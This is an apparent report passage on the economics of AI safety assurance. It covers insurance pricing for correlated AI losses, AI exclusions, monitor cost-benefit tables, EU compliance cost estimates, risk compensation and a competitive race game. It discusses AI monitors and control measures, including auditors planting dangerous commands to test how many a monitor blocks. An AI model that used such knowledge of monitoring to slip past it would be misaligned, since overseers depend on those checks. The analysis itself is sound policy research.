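Insurers also worry about many customers having losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together because of a shared defect, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in an average of one year out of 100.

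The expected loss is the same, but the insurer now needs access to about $1 billion. If that capital costs 8% a year, it adds $80 million to the insurer's annual costs, and each company's premium has to be about $90,000 instead of a little over $10,000. If a monitor then halves the chance of the defect causing a loss, the expected loss falls to $5,000 per company. But the insurer still needs the $1 billion, so the premium falls only to about $85,000, a cut of about 6%.

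This helps explain why insurers offer so little cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

CSIS also notes that losses vary enormously, from the C$812 Air Canada had to pay over a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's settlement. Its examples include risks as different as deepfake fraud and pirated books, which insurers would probably find easier to price separately. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions in cover by 2030, but only if the industry shares data and agrees on standards.

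### How exclusions change the choice

Many ordinary business insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) cites an AIUC report, which estimates that such policies may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells insurance that explicitly covers AI, so it benefits from this message, but researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the report's co-authors.

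Some insurers are seeking to exclude AI risks from their existing policies, and some are selling separate cover for them. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced a form that excludes injury and damage from generative AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers with approval may still choose not to use the exclusion, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes one of the new separate policies, which is for small firms.

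An insurance exclusion can make a monitor more worthwhile. Suppose a company's AI agent wrongly approves four $50,000 payments a year, and a monitor that costs $60,000 a year would stop two of them. The table shows what the company pays for AI losses, AI insurance and the monitor.

| Insurance | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Effect of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy that happens to cover AI | $0 | $60,000 | costs $60,000 |
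| AI excluded | $200,000 | $160,000 | saves $40,000 |
| AI policy priced at expected losses | $200,000 | $160,000 | saves $40,000 |
| AI policy at a flat $150,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 | costs $60,000 |

The monitor prevents $100,000 of losses in every row, but it pays for itself only if the company bears those losses or gets a lower premium. With the flat price, the insurer keeps the benefit unless it makes the monitor a condition of cover.

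Exclusions have a weaker effect on a company that can't pay for its losses. A company with only $100,000 in assets goes bankrupt whether it loses $100,000 or $200,000, so the monitor saves it nothing, and its customers bear the losses it can't pay. The company can't recover much from the model's developer, because OpenAI's standard business terms limit OpenAI's liability to what the company paid it over the previous 12 months. A company that spent $20,000 on the model in that time could recover at most $20,000 of a $1 million loss, though OpenAI makes an exception for some copyright claims.

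The bigger financial benefit of assurance may be access to customers. CSIS points out that businesses often refuse suppliers who can't prove they are insured. If a company needs a certificate to get the insurance required for a $2 million contract, paying $100,000 for certification could be worthwhile even with no discount on the premium. This benefit is relative to not deploying at all, so a company that would have won the contract without the certificate doesn't get it.

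### Can insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers will reward safety work. In 2012, US officials hoped that insurers would offer discounts for good cybersecurity, as they do for fire sprinklers. Instead, most insurers set prices by revenue and sector because checking a customer's computers was difficult and expensive. They relied on questionnaires, which can miss badly configured protections. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where systems are harder to assess and data on past claims soon becomes outdated. They favour rules that require testing and incident reports.

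Trout (2026) is more hopeful in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for AIUC but completed the research before joining. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain protections, such as a second login step. Insurers have also priced new risks with little data. In the 1970s, they estimated one serious nuclear incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

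Trout also argues that even a crude premium helps, because it rises with the amount of activity. Such a premium may improve safety, but it doesn't help a developer recover the cost of a monitor. If every company is charged 1 cent per task, each has a reason not to run too many risky tasks, but a company with an excellent monitor pays the same rate as one with none. On the evidence so far, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about discounts, while Trout has a good case that insurers can demand safeguards as a condition of cover.

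### What compliance costs

Regulation adds to the fixed cost F, which a developer spreads over N tasks. The EU's AI Act requires testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, which together add 5% to 9% to the price. It estimated that users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At €30 an hour, that pays for at most about an hour per working day, so the Commission cannot have expected people to review every output.

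The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated much higher costs of up to €400,000 for a small company with one high-risk system and €31 billion over five years for the European economy. Much of the difference comes from the quality-management system, the internal procedures a company needs to show that it follows the rules. The study behind the Commission's figures estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. CEPS, a Brussels research institute that worked on that study, replied that many companies already have such a system and that the critics had applied high-risk costs too widely.

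Both sides could be right about different companies. A start-up that spends €330,000 on procedures for one €170,000 system nearly triples the system's cost. A medical-device maker that already has procedures might pay little more than the Commission's estimate. A company that sells 100 such systems would spend €3,300 per system on procedures, even if it had none to begin with.

These forecasts predate the law's passage, and nobody can yet check them against the full high-risk rules. According to CSIS, the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It has also eased some requirements for smaller companies.

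Outside auditors are the new fixed cost in the United States. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know exactly what to check. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

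It is too early to know what these audits will cost. If one costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $100 million. The largest companies can therefore afford audits most easily, and might gain if the same rule applied to smaller rivals. Illinois avoids part of this problem by exempting smaller developers. A company could save money if regulators, insurers and customers all accepted the same audit, but F rises again if each demands a different report.

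### Can rules lower costs?

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict, well-designed environmental rules can make companies more competitive. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, so a company that has to reduce it may find a cheaper way to work. Porter developed the argument with Claas van der Linde in 1995, and it became known as the Porter hypothesis. The weak form is that regulation leads to innovation, and the strong form is that this innovation saves more than the regulation costs.

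The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected that a profitable change should not need a law, because companies already have a reason to look for it. Supporters answer that managers miss opportunities because their time is limited, or avoid investments that pay off only later.

Reviews support the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental regulation encourages innovation, better than the strong form, that it improves business performance. Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and Lanoie concluded in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) that regulation tends to encourage innovation, but that the evidence on business performance was mixed. An earlier survey of about 4,200 facilities in seven countries, by Lanoie and colleagues, found that the gains from innovation did not outweigh the direct cost of the rules. Cohen and Tubb analyzed 103 studies in 2018 and found that the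 most common result was no statistically significant effect on competitiveness.

AI rules are too new for a comparable test. They could work as Porter suggests if, for example, a company had to measure its error rates and discovered that a cheap model was good enough for most of its tasks. But a rule that prescribes a method can prevent a saving. If the law requires a person to approve every decision, a company cannot reduce human review, however reliable its monitor is.

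A study of workplace inspections in California gives stronger evidence that outside checks can reduce losses. The state's safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable harm to jobs, sales or the companies' survival.

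The reduction in injuries was worth an estimated $355,000 or so per inspection over five years, counting both injury claims and lost earnings. Part of that goes to workers and insurers rather than employers. But premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for workplace injuries, usually depend on a larger employer's past claims, so safer employers can eventually pay less. Premiums for insuring AI agents mostly don't depend on past claims in this way. AI auditors also may not know what to look for, whereas machinery inspectors look for hazards that have injured people for decades.

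### Safer tasks, but more of them

Even a real saving can lead to more harm if it leads to more use. Suppose a developer runs 1 million tasks a month with 10 harmful errors. A better monitor halves the error rate, and the developer responds by tripling use:

harmful errors = 3 million tasks × 5 per million = 15

If the error rate per task halves but use triples, total harm rises by 50%. Total harm rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, which in this example means whenever use more than doubles.

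The number of tasks could plausibly triple. In the first section's example, a guarded system cut the running cost from 10 cents per task to 3.5. If the price fell by the same percentage and customers kept spending the same amount, they would buy nearly 2.9 times as many tasks. The monitor would then have to cut the error rate by 65% to keep the total harm constant.

Whether the extra use is bad also depends on what it replaces. If people previously did the other 2 million tasks and made eight harmful errors per million, total errors have fallen from 26 a month to 15. If nobody did those tasks before, the five additional errors are a real increase in harm, though the benefits of the extra work may justify it.

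The economist Sam Peltzman made a related argument about cars in 1975. US rules had required seat belts and other protection since the late 1960s, and engineers expected far fewer deaths. Peltzman used earlier data to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual number was about the same. He argued that protected drivers took more risks, which economists call risk compensation, so the rules saved some people in cars but endangered pedestrians.

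Leon Robertson criticised Peltzman's data and methods in 1977, and John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that reasonable changes to the statistical model made the rules look beneficial. Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of seat-belt laws found that belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that they made people drive more dangerously. Risk compensation can happen, but there is little reason to assume it cancels the whole benefit of a safety measure.

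There is no comparable study of AI developers, but two cases are suggestive. Fable 5.1's developer paired improved classifiers with a model that was better at hacking, and Waymo moved onto freeways after a strong record on city streets. Both companies used better safety to do something riskier, but that does not show that total harm rose.

### When competitors respond

Competition can make the problem worse. In the safety-performance models of the political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors, developers compete to build the most capable system while choosing how much to spend on making it safe. A more capable system is more dangerous unless its safety improves too. Cheaper safety reduces the danger at any given level of capability, but it also encourages developers to push capability further. Overall risk can fall or rise, depending on which effect is larger.

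A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two developers compete for a market worth $100 million, and each can be cautious or fast. If they choose the same speed, each gets $50 million. Otherwise the fast one gets $80 million and the cautious one $20 million. A cautious developer never has an accident. A fast one has a 20% chance of an accident that costs it $200 million, but a better monitor would cut that chance to 10%. The table shows one developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

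| | Competitor is cautious | Competitor is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 20 |
| Fast, without the monitor | 40 | 10 |
| Fast, with the monitor | 60 | 30 |

Without the monitor, each company earns more by being cautious, whatever its competitor does, so both are cautious and earn $50 million each. With the monitor, being fast always earns more, so both become fast. Their earnings fall to $30 million each, and the chance of at least one accident rises from zero to 19%. Both companies would be better off if neither had the monitor, even though it works exactly as advertised.

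A much better monitor would largely solve the problem. If it cut each developer's chance of an accident to 1%, both would still go fast, but each would earn $48 million and the overall chance of an accident would be about 2%. A charge for going fast would also work. With the 10% monitor, any charge above $10 million would make both developers cautious again. The charge could be a fine or, as Trout describes, an insurance premium that rises with risky activity. A fine would have to be large enough, though, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

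Such models show what could happen under their assumptions. Nobody has measured whether real AI developers take more risk when safety gets cheaper.

### Which safety measures developers choose

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and so picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Better technology then gives the developer more safety for the same loss of usefulness. The post also argues that a developer that becomes more capable may put more into safety, because further capability is worth less to it. A saving from cheaper assurance could have the same effect, which would counteract the race in the table.

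This reasoning fails when the developer has to satisfy someone else. Suppose a company has $50,000 to spend on either a monitor that would prevent 30 harmful errors a year or a set of written procedures that would prevent five but is required for an insurance certificate. The monitor would prevent more errors, but a developer that needs the certificate to win a contract will buy the procedures, and may be right to do so commercially. If so, the insurer or regulator has made the less effective safeguard more profitable.

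Redwood Research sees an advantage in techniques that outsiders can evaluate even if the developer is not sincerely trying to make them work. Monitoring can be one such technique, because an auditor could plant dangerous commands among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor blocks, as Anthropic's research vendor did with Claude Code. An insurer could base a discount on the result once it had enough claims to know how well the score predicts losses.
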